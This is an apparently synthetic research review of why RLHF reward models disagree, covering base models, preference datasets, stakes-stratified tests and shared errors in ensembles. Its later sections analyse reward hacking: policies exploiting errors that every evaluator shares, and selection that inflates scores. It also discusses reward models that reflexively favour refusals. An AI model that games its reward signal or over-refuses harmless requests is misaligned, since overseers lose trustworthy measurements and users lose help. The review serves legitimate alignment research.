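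Their own training method may have had a milder effect of the same kind. They trained only LoRA adapters, and full fine-tuning might close the gap with less data. They also fixed the random seeds and appear to have trained one model for each setting, so it is unclear how much the gap varies from run to run. The two base models differ in size as well as in origin, but size is an unlikely explanation because the same pattern appears across much larger models.

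The most serious limitation is the reliance on one-word answers. These can be searched exhaustively, but people rarely ask a chatbot for one word, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may have no effect on a page of medical advice. The 2025 study found similar patterns in longer sequences, but only by searching for extreme scores, and many of the sequences were ungrammatical. Neither study trained a chatbot against the reward models. The studies show that two reward models trained on identical data can differ systematically in their values, but not how often that difference changes an answer that matters to a user.

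Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same preference data, tuning only the learning rate for each. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size improved scores on RewardBench, which compares full-length responses, by 3% to 14%. They measured accuracy, not values, but a difference in accuracy sets a minimum for disagreement. If one model orders 86% of pairs correctly and another 74%, they must order at least 12% of the pairs differently.

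Their comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B is the most informative for this purpose, because all four share the same pretraining. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that the resulting reward models ordered correctly.

| Starting point | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
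| Hermes 3 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

The Hermes and Tulu versions are within about a point of each other on difficult chat and safety but almost 12 points apart on reasoning. A developer who tested them only on safety would have considered them interchangeable. A base model's influence therefore comes partly from pretraining and partly from whatever its developer did afterwards, which often includes training on human preferences. A reward model built on a finished chatbot can inherit judgments from an earlier preference dataset that the reward model's developer has never seen.

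### Changing the preference data

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did the reverse and trained the same base models, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, on four public datasets. For HH-RLHF, people compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback is largely synthetic, LMSYS comes from a public site for comparing chatbots, and SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

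On RewardBench, models trained on UltraFeedback scored highest on chat, those trained on HH-RLHF on reasoning, and those trained on SafeRLHF on safety, regardless of the number of training examples. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Adding data nearly always improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but it often failed to improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. This limits the earlier finding that more comparisons bring Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models closer to agreement, because models that agree after training on more data from one source can still differ from models trained on another.

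Datasets also differ in how noisy their labels are, which changes the size of score gaps more than the ranking of responses. Shen and colleagues measured this by reversing some of the labels. If 90% of raters prefer one response to another, a score gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. If 30% of all labels are reversed, the recorded share falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, and the best gap falls to 0.66. The preferred response still scores higher, so best-of-n sampling would still select it, but a policy trained with the same β would move toward it much less.

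As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the trained models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, which they describe as fairly robust. The lower end is less reassuring, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept 79% of that accuracy.

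Raters also reward different traits in different datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures these preferences in three datasets. In the table, a positive number means raters tended to choose the response with more of the trait, and a negative number means they tended to reject it.

| Trait of the response | MultiPref | Public chatbot comparisons | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
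| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Raters in all three datasets favoured longer answers, so reward models trained on them would probably agree about length, whether or not users need longer answers. The models are more likely to disagree about politeness and formatting. Raters in the public chatbot comparisons also showed almost no preference for responses that were less harmful or raised ethical considerations, unlike raters in the other two datasets. A reward model trained only on those comparisons might therefore differ from the others most on sensitive requests. These predictions are based on the raters' choices, since the analysis did not cover reward models trained on them.

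Some developers use one reward model to clean the data for the next. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scores the pairs in several common datasets with an independent reward model and identifies those in which the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. Such a pair may be mislabeled, but the reward model may also be wrong, or the rater may have had an unusual preference. Deleting these pairs would make the next reward model agree more with the one that did the filtering, so their agreement would be little independent evidence that either model is right.

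A study of how populations differ would ideally have people in different countries compare the same responses, then train the same base model on each country's answers. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes close to this. It fine-tunes separate copies of an existing reward model on the PRISM comparisons from each of seven countries (Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa). It leaves out the United States and the United Kingdom, whose participants it treats as the majority. The copies share a base model and all earlier training, so their differences come from the last stage.

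Nationality may not fully explain those differences. The countries may have supplied different numbers of comparisons, and their participants may have asked about different subjects. Every copy also started from the same trained reward model, so the copies share some of its judgments and are probably more alike than separately trained models would be. According to the study, very high accuracy on one country's preferences may also be a sign of bias. Having all seven models rank the same responses to the same prompts would measure disagreement between populations directly.

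### Selecting with one model and evaluating with another

Researchers often check an optimized chatbot with a reward model that wasn't used in the optimization. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined how well each of three public reward models could check a chatbot optimized against another. They used Qwen3-8B to generate ten responses to each of 300 prompts, then ranked the responses with UltraRM-13B and two Skywork models, one based on Qwen3 8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B.

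| Pair of reward models | Response pairs ranked oppositely | Same top response | Implied Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 35.7% | 0.38 |
| Two random rankings | 50% | 10% | 0 |

Reward models built on different data and base models disagree much more than copies that differ only in their seeds. T5 models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary from 16 candidates 40% of the time. Agreeing on one of 16 candidates is harder than agreeing on one of ten, and the tasks also differed.

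These figures give a rough estimate of regret. If the two models' scores for a prompt's responses follow a joint normal distribution, a Kendall correlation of τ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of sin(πτ/2). That Pearson correlation is also the fraction of the possible gain in one model's score that a developer gets by choosing responses with the other model. The fraction is about 30% for UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen and 56% for UltraRM and Skywork-Llama, so a developer who followed the wrong model would lose about 70% or 44% of the available gain, compared with about 24% for the T5 models. Real scores may not be normal. Users also might not notice these losses in score, because many of the ten responses may have been about equally good to a human reader.

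Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in preference data, but their comparison can't establish this because the base models differ as well. The two Skywork models also belong to different generations of the developer's work, so they differ in more than their base.

They then used one reward model to guide the language model's choice of words and another to score the results. Their reshaped reward did better than the plain one in all three combinations they tried, which is evidence that the improvement was not specific to the guiding model. The gain was 0.31 points when UltraRM guided and Skywork-Llama scored, but only 0.06 when Skywork-Qwen guided and UltraRM scored. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the greater mismatch between the second pair. But the two gains are hard to compare, because UltraRM and Skywork-Llama score on different scales and the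 two tests used different methods of guiding the text. Dividing each gain by the spread of the scoring model's outputs would at least have put them in comparable units.

A low score from a second reward model may therefore mean that the optimization exploited an error in the first model, or that the second model had different preferences from the start. Measuring how much the two reward models disagree on the starting model's responses, as Wang and colleagues did, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the two models ranked 40% of pairs in opposite orders before optimization, a low score afterwards is weak evidence of overoptimization.

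### When the prompt states what the user wants

Some disagreement between reward models may arise because the prompt does not specify what the user wants. A model trained on raters who liked detail will prefer a long answer, while a model trained on other raters may prefer a short one, and both can be reasonable. If the user asks for a short answer, this reason for disagreement disappears, provided the models' scores reflect the request.

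*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models favor the response that suits each prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response was then paired with a prompt written to suit it. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model has to give the matching response the highest score. Response quality should have little effect on the result, since all four responses are meant to be acceptable and each is the right choice for one of the prompts.

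Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses at once, did best of 24 reward models and judging methods. It picked the matching response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Skywork's much smaller Qwen-based reward model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 49.16% and ordered 69.97% of individual pairs correctly. If its three comparisons for each prompt had been independent, that pairwise accuracy would have led it to the matching response only 34% of the time.

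The ranking of reward models also depends on the test. Malik and colleagues found that the Llama-based model in the same Skywork series scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while the Qwen-based one scored 78.4. The widest gap, 66.3 to 50.0, was in following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. In mathematics they were less than a point apart. On RMGAP the Qwen-based model scored higher, at 49.2% to 46.6%. A developer choosing between these two models would need to know whether users are more likely to set exact constraints or ask for a particular style.

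RMGAP covers only style and only English, and language models wrote both its prompts and its responses. Zhou and Li also did not test whether better scores lead to better chatbots after training. Failing to match a requested tone matters less than giving wrong advice, but the result makes it seem less likely that clearer prompts alone would make reward models agree.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. Skywork's Qwen-based model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B did so in only 16%, and a 7-billion-parameter model that also ranked all four at once did so in under 2%. The measure is strict, since swapping just the two worst responses counts as a failure. But a model whose rankings change this often with wording will appear to disagree with any other model, whatever their data and base models.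 Averaging each model's scores over several wordings of a prompt before comparing models would remove some of this noise.

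## Whether disagreement concentrates on consequential cases

A developer cannot tell from the overall disagreement rate whether two reward models disagree mostly on consequential cases. If the models rank 10% of response pairs in opposite orders, those pairs may be mostly about birthday poems, where disagreement hardly matters, or mostly about drug doses, where it could injure someone.

A *consequential* decision is a choice between responses where picking the wrong one does substantial harm or forgoes substantial benefit. Examples of wrong choices are recommending a toxic dose and refusing to tell a worried parent the safe dose. The claim that reward models disagree most on consequential decisions is easy to confuse with the claim that they disagree most where the choice changes the policy's behaviour, or with the claim that they disagree most where people's values conflict.

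Evidence about behaviour or values is not evidence about harm, because a decision can matter in one of these ways and not the others. Switching from paragraphs to bullet points changes most of a chatbot's answers but rarely hurts anyone. People hold opposing values on the death penalty, yet choosing one fair summary of the debate over another may do little damage. A toxic dose does serious harm even though nobody's values favour it.

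Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward gap between two responses depends on the share of raters who prefer one of them, not on how much damage the other would do. If 95% of raters reject a toxic dose and 95% reject a clumsy sentence, the gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in both cases. Regret averages these gaps, so it counts the two mistakes equally, and someone has to judge the stakes separately.

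### Where the choice changes behaviour

The claim about behaviour has the best support. In the T5 experiment on Reddit summaries, optimization moved the policy toward responses that plausible reward models ranked less and less alike. Disagreement also seems to be a better sign of low quality when responses are unusual. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two reward models that were trained on a gold reward model's labels and differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, so disagreement was almost useless as a sign of low quality for those responses. It was −0.70 on unusual responses that an adversarial method had generated to raise disagreement. The stronger correlation may come partly from the wider range of disagreement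 among the adversarial responses.

Among ordinary responses, two reward models should disagree most often where the choice matters least. Suppose each model's score gap between two responses equals the true gap in quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The models then rank the two responses in opposite orders 50% of the time if the true gap is zero, 27% if it is s, and 4% if it is 2s. Most disagreements are between responses of nearly equal quality, so choosing the worse one makes little difference.

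In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings of responses to open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They tested six reward models and four language-model judges, among others, against 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 response pairs. The models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when the responses were of similar quality or when raters disagreed strongly.

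The drop for responses of similar quality could occur even if the models' errors are no larger there, because a narrower range of quality lowers the correlation on its own. For example, if a model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality over all responses, halving the spread in quality while leaving the errors unchanged lowers the correlation to 0.35. Jiang and colleagues also compared models with people, not with one another. Their result mainly shows that any comparison of high-stakes and low-stakes cases has to take near ties into account.

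### Where people's values conflict

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why people choose different responses. They used two datasets with several raters per pair of responses, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

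| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
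| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements concern style or ambiguity, and few people would call them consequential. The share involving refusals depends heavily on which requests a dataset contains. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to make models harmless, which may explain why safety refusals appear there but not in the HelpSteer2 sample.

Disagreements over refusal were more common among the most divisive requests. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the whole distribution of ratings and used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and eight involved an ambiguous request. The benchmark's language-model judge preferred the complying response in all 21 of the comply-or-refuse cases. If other judges also prefer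 compliance, they will agree with one another on requests that divide people.

Ordinary reward models' scores also did little to show which pairs were contested. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, separated the two responses by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed and by 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed. Developers often reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote, which hides the disagreement, but training on every individual label did not solve the problem. Using small score gaps to identify contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing with six single-score models.

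Political opinions test values more directly. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements matched by topic. Three public reward models, built by different developers from different data, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, though the gap varied by topic. In a regression that pools the three models, right-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points lower than left-leaning ones on climate change but about 0.1 points higher on taxation.

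People's values plainly conflict on politics, yet these reward models leaned the same way on average. Two models with the same average lean can still rank individual pairs differently, since each could prefer the right-leaning statement on different pairs. Fulay and colleagues did not report how often this happened. They also scored statements without a user's question, and language models wrote the statements, so the reward models may have responded partly to differences in wording.

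In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven public reward models with answers to American opinion surveys. For each model, Elle ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely their answers matched the model's scores. The average Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, so the models' scores mostly matched the same groups best. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and supporters of political parties (0.83) but low for ethnic groups (0.30). The models also showed different stereotypes on tests of social bias.

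The evidence on values is mixed. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models rank words about freedom and love differently, but public reward models share political leanings and rank many demographic groups alike. Developers who use disagreement between models to detect contested values will miss those on which all the models agree.

### Where a mistake does serious harm

No study appears to have tested the harm claim directly, which would mean grading decisions by severity and comparing how often plausible reward models disagree at each grade. The closest evidence comes from safety benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a reward model gives a refusal the higher score.

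Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* and identified three patterns in how reward models behaved on its safety questions. Some models distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, some almost always scored refusals higher, and some almost always scored compliance higher. The table gives examples, with the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly.

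| Reward model | Dangerous requests, should refuse | Offensive requests, should refuse | Harmless requests with alarming words, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0 | 97.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 94.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 92.4 |

The difference between two models' accuracies sets a minimum for how often they disagree, and the sum of their error rates sets a maximum. ArmoRM and Zephyr-7B-Gemma scored 96.9% and 95.8% on ordinary chat, so they disagreed on between 1% and 7% of those pairs. They disagreed on between 23% and 28% of reasoning pairs, between 27% and 74% of difficult chat pairs, and between 68% and 82% of pairs involving dangerous requests. Because the last two ranges overlap, we can't tell whether the models disagreed more on dangerous requests than on difficult chat.

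These two models disagreed far more often on dangerous requests than on ordinary chat. But Lambert and colleagues chose the models in their safety table to illustrate contrasting behaviour, and the two were trained on different data, so each may not count as plausible when judged against the other's training set.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite answer for two newer models. On RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the one correct response out of four, the Llama-based and Qwen-based versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 96.7% and 94.0% on safety, so they chose different responses on at most 9% of those questions. On precise instructions, they scored 66.3% and 50.0%, so they differed on at least 16%. All the leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 88% and 97% on safety, but between 35% and 66% on precise instructions.

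Newer models may have become more alike on safety because more developers now train for it. The benchmark's construction also favours agreement. Malik and colleagues kept its safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, and they checked every example by hand. These choices make the scores easier to interpret but remove many of the cases where reward models might differ.

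Small changes in training data can affect safety more than other abilities. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of another Zephyr model that differed only in how their developers had filtered one preference dataset. The versions scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety, but 62.5% and 62.7% on difficult chat. Lambert and colleagues link the difference in safety to the removal of refusals from the data. The models must have disagreed on at least 13% of the safety pairs, but they could have disagreed just as often on difficult chat despite their nearly equal scores.

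Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models from the same base models on either the helpfulness half or the harmlessness half of one dataset. On requests that a model should refuse, the harmlessness models were right 98.7% of the time and the helpfulness models 11.5%. On harmless requests that contain alarming words, the harmlessness models were right 5.8% of the time and the helpfulness models 91.4%. The two kinds of model therefore disagreed on at least 85% of the requests in each set.

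They disagreed almost as much on ordinary questions. On chat pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the harmlessness models were right 15.9% of the time and the helpfulness models 95.6%, which implies disagreement on at least about 80% of pairs. This suggests that the models learned nearly opposite habits from the two halves of the data and applied them to most subjects. From the safety results alone, a developer would have concluded instead that disagreement concentrates on dangerous requests. Because the models were deliberately trained on very different data, the results show that training data can cause large disagreements, but not how much plausible models usually disagree.

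Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward heads come closer to a set of plausible models because they learned from the same data. The raw scores of what appear to be the same heads varied more on safety prompts than on chat prompts, but the arbitrary prompt constants could explain the difference.

Language-model judges can agree closely on what is harmful. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a DeepSeek model used the same rubric as a Claude model to re-grade 300 answers that the Claude model had graded for harmfulness. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88. It was between 0.88 and 0.99 for three other measures in the study, so harmfulness did not stand out as a source of disagreement. However, sharing a rubric removes one source of difference, and grading single answers is easier than ranking two slightly unsafe ones.

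Judges that agree in this way can still be wrong. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that other safety classifiers repeated about half of one judge's confident mistakes on harmful responses.

### A test with separate samples for each level of stakes

The components needed for a direct test already exist. For example, *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) uses test pairs ordered by the severity of a violation, but it reports accuracy rather than disagreement between models. A developer could run the test as follows.

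The developer starts with real users' prompts and samples several responses to each from the current policy. At first, the policy may rarely produce a harmful answer, so few pairs of responses would be consequential. The developer should therefore repeat the test as training changes the policy.

Labellers then grade the stakes of each pair on a written scale, such as trivial, moderate or serious. They don't see any reward scores, because if they know that two models disagree about a pair, they may look harder for something serious in it. The scale should count lost benefits as well as harms, because otherwise labellers will grade a needless refusal of medical advice as trivial.

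Labellers should grade the pair of responses, not just the prompt. If both responses to a request for a weapon are sound refusals, it matters little which one the reward model picks. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows how much labels on prompts can differ from labels on responses. Seven language models answered 6,000 prompts, 53% of which were labelled malicious, but only 1,535 of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs (3.7%) were harmful. Only 18 prompts drew a harmful answer from all seven models.

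Next, the developer samples each level of stakes separately. If 1% of pairs are consequential, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten, and finding 300 would mean reading about 30,000. A classifier that takes little compute can flag pairs that are likely to be consequential for people to grade. The classifier may miss a whole class of serious mistakes, so the developer must also grade a random sample of the pairs it did not flag. To estimate how common each level is in real use, the developer must record the sampling rates.

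Comparing serious and trivial pairs also requires controlling for how close the two answers are in quality. Serious pairs may often contain one obviously bad answer, while the answers in trivial pairs are often nearly equal. The raw flip rate (how often the two models order a pair oppositely) could then be lower for serious pairs even if the models were worse at judging them. The developer should also compare flip rates among pairs that are equally easy to separate, as measured by human ratings or a model outside the comparison. Grouping pairs by the compared models' own scores would be circular, because when the models order a pair oppositely, their score gaps have opposite signs, so the average gap tends to be small.

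The raw rate determines how much harm disagreement does in practice, and the matched rate shows whether disagreement is more common in high-stakes cases than in low-stakes cases of similar difficulty.

Finally, the developer compares flip rates and regret across the levels of stakes, with confidence intervals. The developer should calculate regret at the n or β planned for the real system, in both directions between the models, and with one scale factor per model across all levels. If each prompt contributes several pairs, the intervals must account for the similarity among those pairs. Lee and colleagues handle a similar problem by resampling whole prompts, since eight responses to one prompt are not independent.

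### What the numbers can hide

Suppose 1% of cases are consequential. Two models order 30% of those oppositely and 10% of the rest. Their overall flip rate is

0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.102, or 10.2%.

If disagreement were 10% at both levels of stakes, the overall rate would be 10.0%. A random sample would need about 88,000 pairs to estimate the overall rate to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence. A sample of 600 pairs, with 300 from each level, would be enough to estimate the two flip rates at about 30% ± 5 points and 10% ± 3 points, and the difference between them at 20 ± 6 points.

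To estimate the cost, multiply each level's share of cases by its flip rate and by the cost of an error:

expected cost = Σ (share of cases × flip rate × cost per error).

This assumes that a flip is equally likely to lead to an error at each level. Suppose an error in a consequential case does 100 times as much harm as one elsewhere.

| | Consequential cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 1% | 99% |
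| Flip rate | 30% | 10% |
| Share of all flips | 3% | 97% |
| Relative cost of an error | 100 | 1 |
| Share of expected cost | 75% | 25% |

The consequential cases account for 3% of the flips and 75% of the expected loss. Even if their flip rate were only 10%, they would account for about half of the expected loss. A developer may therefore have good reason to worry about consequential cases without evidence that disagreement concentrates there. The flip rate among these cases matters more than whether it exceeds the rate elsewhere.

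Finding no flips also doesn't rule out disagreement on consequential cases. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At that limit, consequential cases would still account for about 9% of the expected cost in the example. Among a million requests, 10,000 would be consequential, and the models could disagree on as many as 100 of them.

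The limit is weaker if the 300 cases come from only 30 prompts. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes for the same prompt, the sample is equivalent to about 55 independent cases, and the upper limit rises to about 5%. Resampling prompts does not help, because the original set has no flips and so every resample has none either.

### Shallow agreement and disputed stakes

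Refusal training can teach two reward models to prefer any refusal whenever a prompt contains alarming words. Both models will then do well, and agree, on RewardBench's dangerous and offensive subsets, where the correct response is a refusal and the wrong one is harmful text. But this agreement does not show how they would rank two answers that both address the request, one with a safe dose and one with a toxic dose.

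Pairs that include a refusal can dominate the average disagreement rate. Suppose 90% of the consequential pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer, and two models disagree on 2% of them. The other 10% compare two substantive answers, and the models disagree on 30% of those. The overall rate is 4.8%, which would look low next to a rate of 10% on trivial pairs. The developer should report the two kinds of pair separately and include harmless requests with alarming words, where habitual refusal is a mistake.

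Test pairs can also be designed so that such shortcuts fail. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes pairs of harmful and sound answers to everyday questions, including medical and financial ones. Length and hedging vary independently of which answer is harmful. Half of the harmful answers do damage by recommending something and half by leaving something out, so a model cannot succeed just by preferring caution. The sound answers do not recommend seeing a doctor when a direct answer is safe. Disagreement on pairs like these would be stronger evidence about the models' judgment of harm than disagreement about refusals. Language models wrote the answers, though, so a developer would still need to repeat the test on the policy's own responses.

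People may also dispute the stakes. Raters in Zhang and colleagues' samples disagreed about some refusals, including ones that concerned physically disciplining a pet or a video game about overthrowing the US government. One labeller may see serious harm in helping the game designer, while another sees harm only in refusing. If the labellers settle such disputes by majority vote, the result depends partly on who they are. If the developer discards the disputed pairs, the test will cover only cases with obvious stakes, where reward models may be most likely to agree.

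When consequential cases are rare, even occasional labelling errors can distort their measured flip rate. In the earlier example, suppose labellers recognize every consequential pair but also mark 1% of the others as consequential. About half of the pairs in the consequential sample are then ordinary ones, and the measured flip rate is 20% instead of 30%. Having several people label each pair reduces such errors. If they still disagree, the developer can calculate the flip rates separately from each person's labels and check whether the conclusion changes.

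## Errors that all the models share

Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way may both be right, or they may share the same error. In the factual-consistency experiment described earlier, every member of the ensemble rewarded summaries for leaving out numbers, so comparing the members would not have exposed the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* separates the error that models share from the errors each makes alone, and uses this to work out what their agreement can show.

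### Shared and individual error

Take m reward models whose scores are on a common scale, with each prompt's arbitrary constant removed. Write model j's score for a response y as

r_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y),

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the models make, and u_j is an error that only model j makes. Assume that these errors average zero over the policy's responses and are independent of one another.

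Averaging the m scores gives q + c plus the average of the individual errors. The individual errors partly cancel, so their average has only 1/m of the variance of a single one, but the shared error c does not shrink. Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between each model's score and the ensemble's average, depends only on the individual errors, because subtracting the average removes both q and c.

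Let σ² be the variance of one model's total error and ρ the correlation between two models' errors. The shared error then has variance ρσ² and each individual error has variance (1 − ρ)σ², which gives

error variance of the average = σ²(1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m),

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m.

These two quantities always add up to σ², so among models of a given accuracy, less disagreement means a less accurate average. The table shows this for σ² = 1.

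| Models | Error correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If two models' errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their expected disagreement is 0.05, and the error variance of their average is 0.95. Two better models, with independent errors of variance 0.1, have the same expected disagreement, but the error variance of their average is 0.05, which is 19 times lower. A developer who knows only the disagreement can't tell these two ensembles apart.

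Another way to express the loss is the *effective number* of models, meaning how many models with independent errors would produce an equally accurate average:

m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When the models' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.9, two models are equivalent to 1.05 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.10. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many models the developer adds.

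### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A more elaborate statistic than disagreement would not solve the problem. The proof takes only a few steps. Choose any function h(y) that averages zero over the policy's responses, add it to the quality and subtract it from the shared error:

q′ = q + h and c′ = c − h.

Each model's score is then q′ + c′ + u_j = q + c + u_j, the same as before. Any average, correlation or measure of disagreement computed from the scores is therefore unchanged, although the shared error has changed from c to c′. If h = c, the shared error becomes zero, because all of it is counted as quality.

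Suppose every model scores a medical answer one point higher if it recommends seeing a doctor. Such answers may be one point better, or they may be no better, in which case every model overrates them. The scores are the same in both cases, and adding a hundred more models that give the same extra point would not show which case is true.

A developer can learn more by assuming how shared errors arise, as some methods for combining judges do, but the estimate then depends on those assumptions being right. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, instead allows for two explanations of agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive.

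### How much selection can exploit the error

The winner's curse applies to ensembles too, whether the error is shared or individual. Let v be the error variance of the ensemble's average. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's average score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v · log n)

in expectation. The reason is that the selected response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the n candidates, and the expected value of that largest error is at most this amount. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the n candidates, is at most twice as large.

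For the pair with v = 0.95, the bound on overstatement is 2.3 points at n = 16 and 3.6 points at n = 1,000. For the pair with v = 0.05, it is 0.53 and 0.83 points. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, n, so reducing v lowers it more than modestly reducing n does.

These are upper limits. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12%. The assumptions are also demanding, because measuring the variance of the errors doesn't show how heavy their tails are. If the candidates depend on earlier scores, the limits hold only if the errors still average zero and their tails are no heavier than before. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy toward responses that all the models overrate.

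### Tests on real reward models

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also tested public reward models and found that a panel of four from three families was worth about 1.5 independent ones, whichever of two small language models supplied the responses. With 32 candidate responses from one of these language models, the overstatement fell from 1.19 for a single reward model to 0.80 for the panel, but the loss in quality fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. Another reward model stood in for true quality, so its errors affect all these figures. The test also included only one panel of four, so it can't separate the effect of adding models from the effect of which models were added.

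A later test compared the plain average of reward models' scores with five other rules for combining them, such as taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the models to minimize their combined error. It used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and tried every combination of five reward models. With all five models and 32 candidate answers, the plain average selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems and the other rules for 7.5% to 10.8%. No rule was significantly better than the plain average, which beat single models by 2.8 percentage points. The test could have missed a useful weighting rule, because it had only 120 problems and the language model solved only 3% of them per attempt.

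The researchers also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee about the selected response. They estimated v from pairs of answers to 80 problems and added an allowance for sampling error. The median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance was about 0.61. As a result, none of the 855 versions of the guarantee excluded any possible outcome. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would have required about 100,000 pairs.

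### Correlated errors among language models

How much an ensemble helps depends heavily on ρ, and studies of language models find that ρ is often substantial. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

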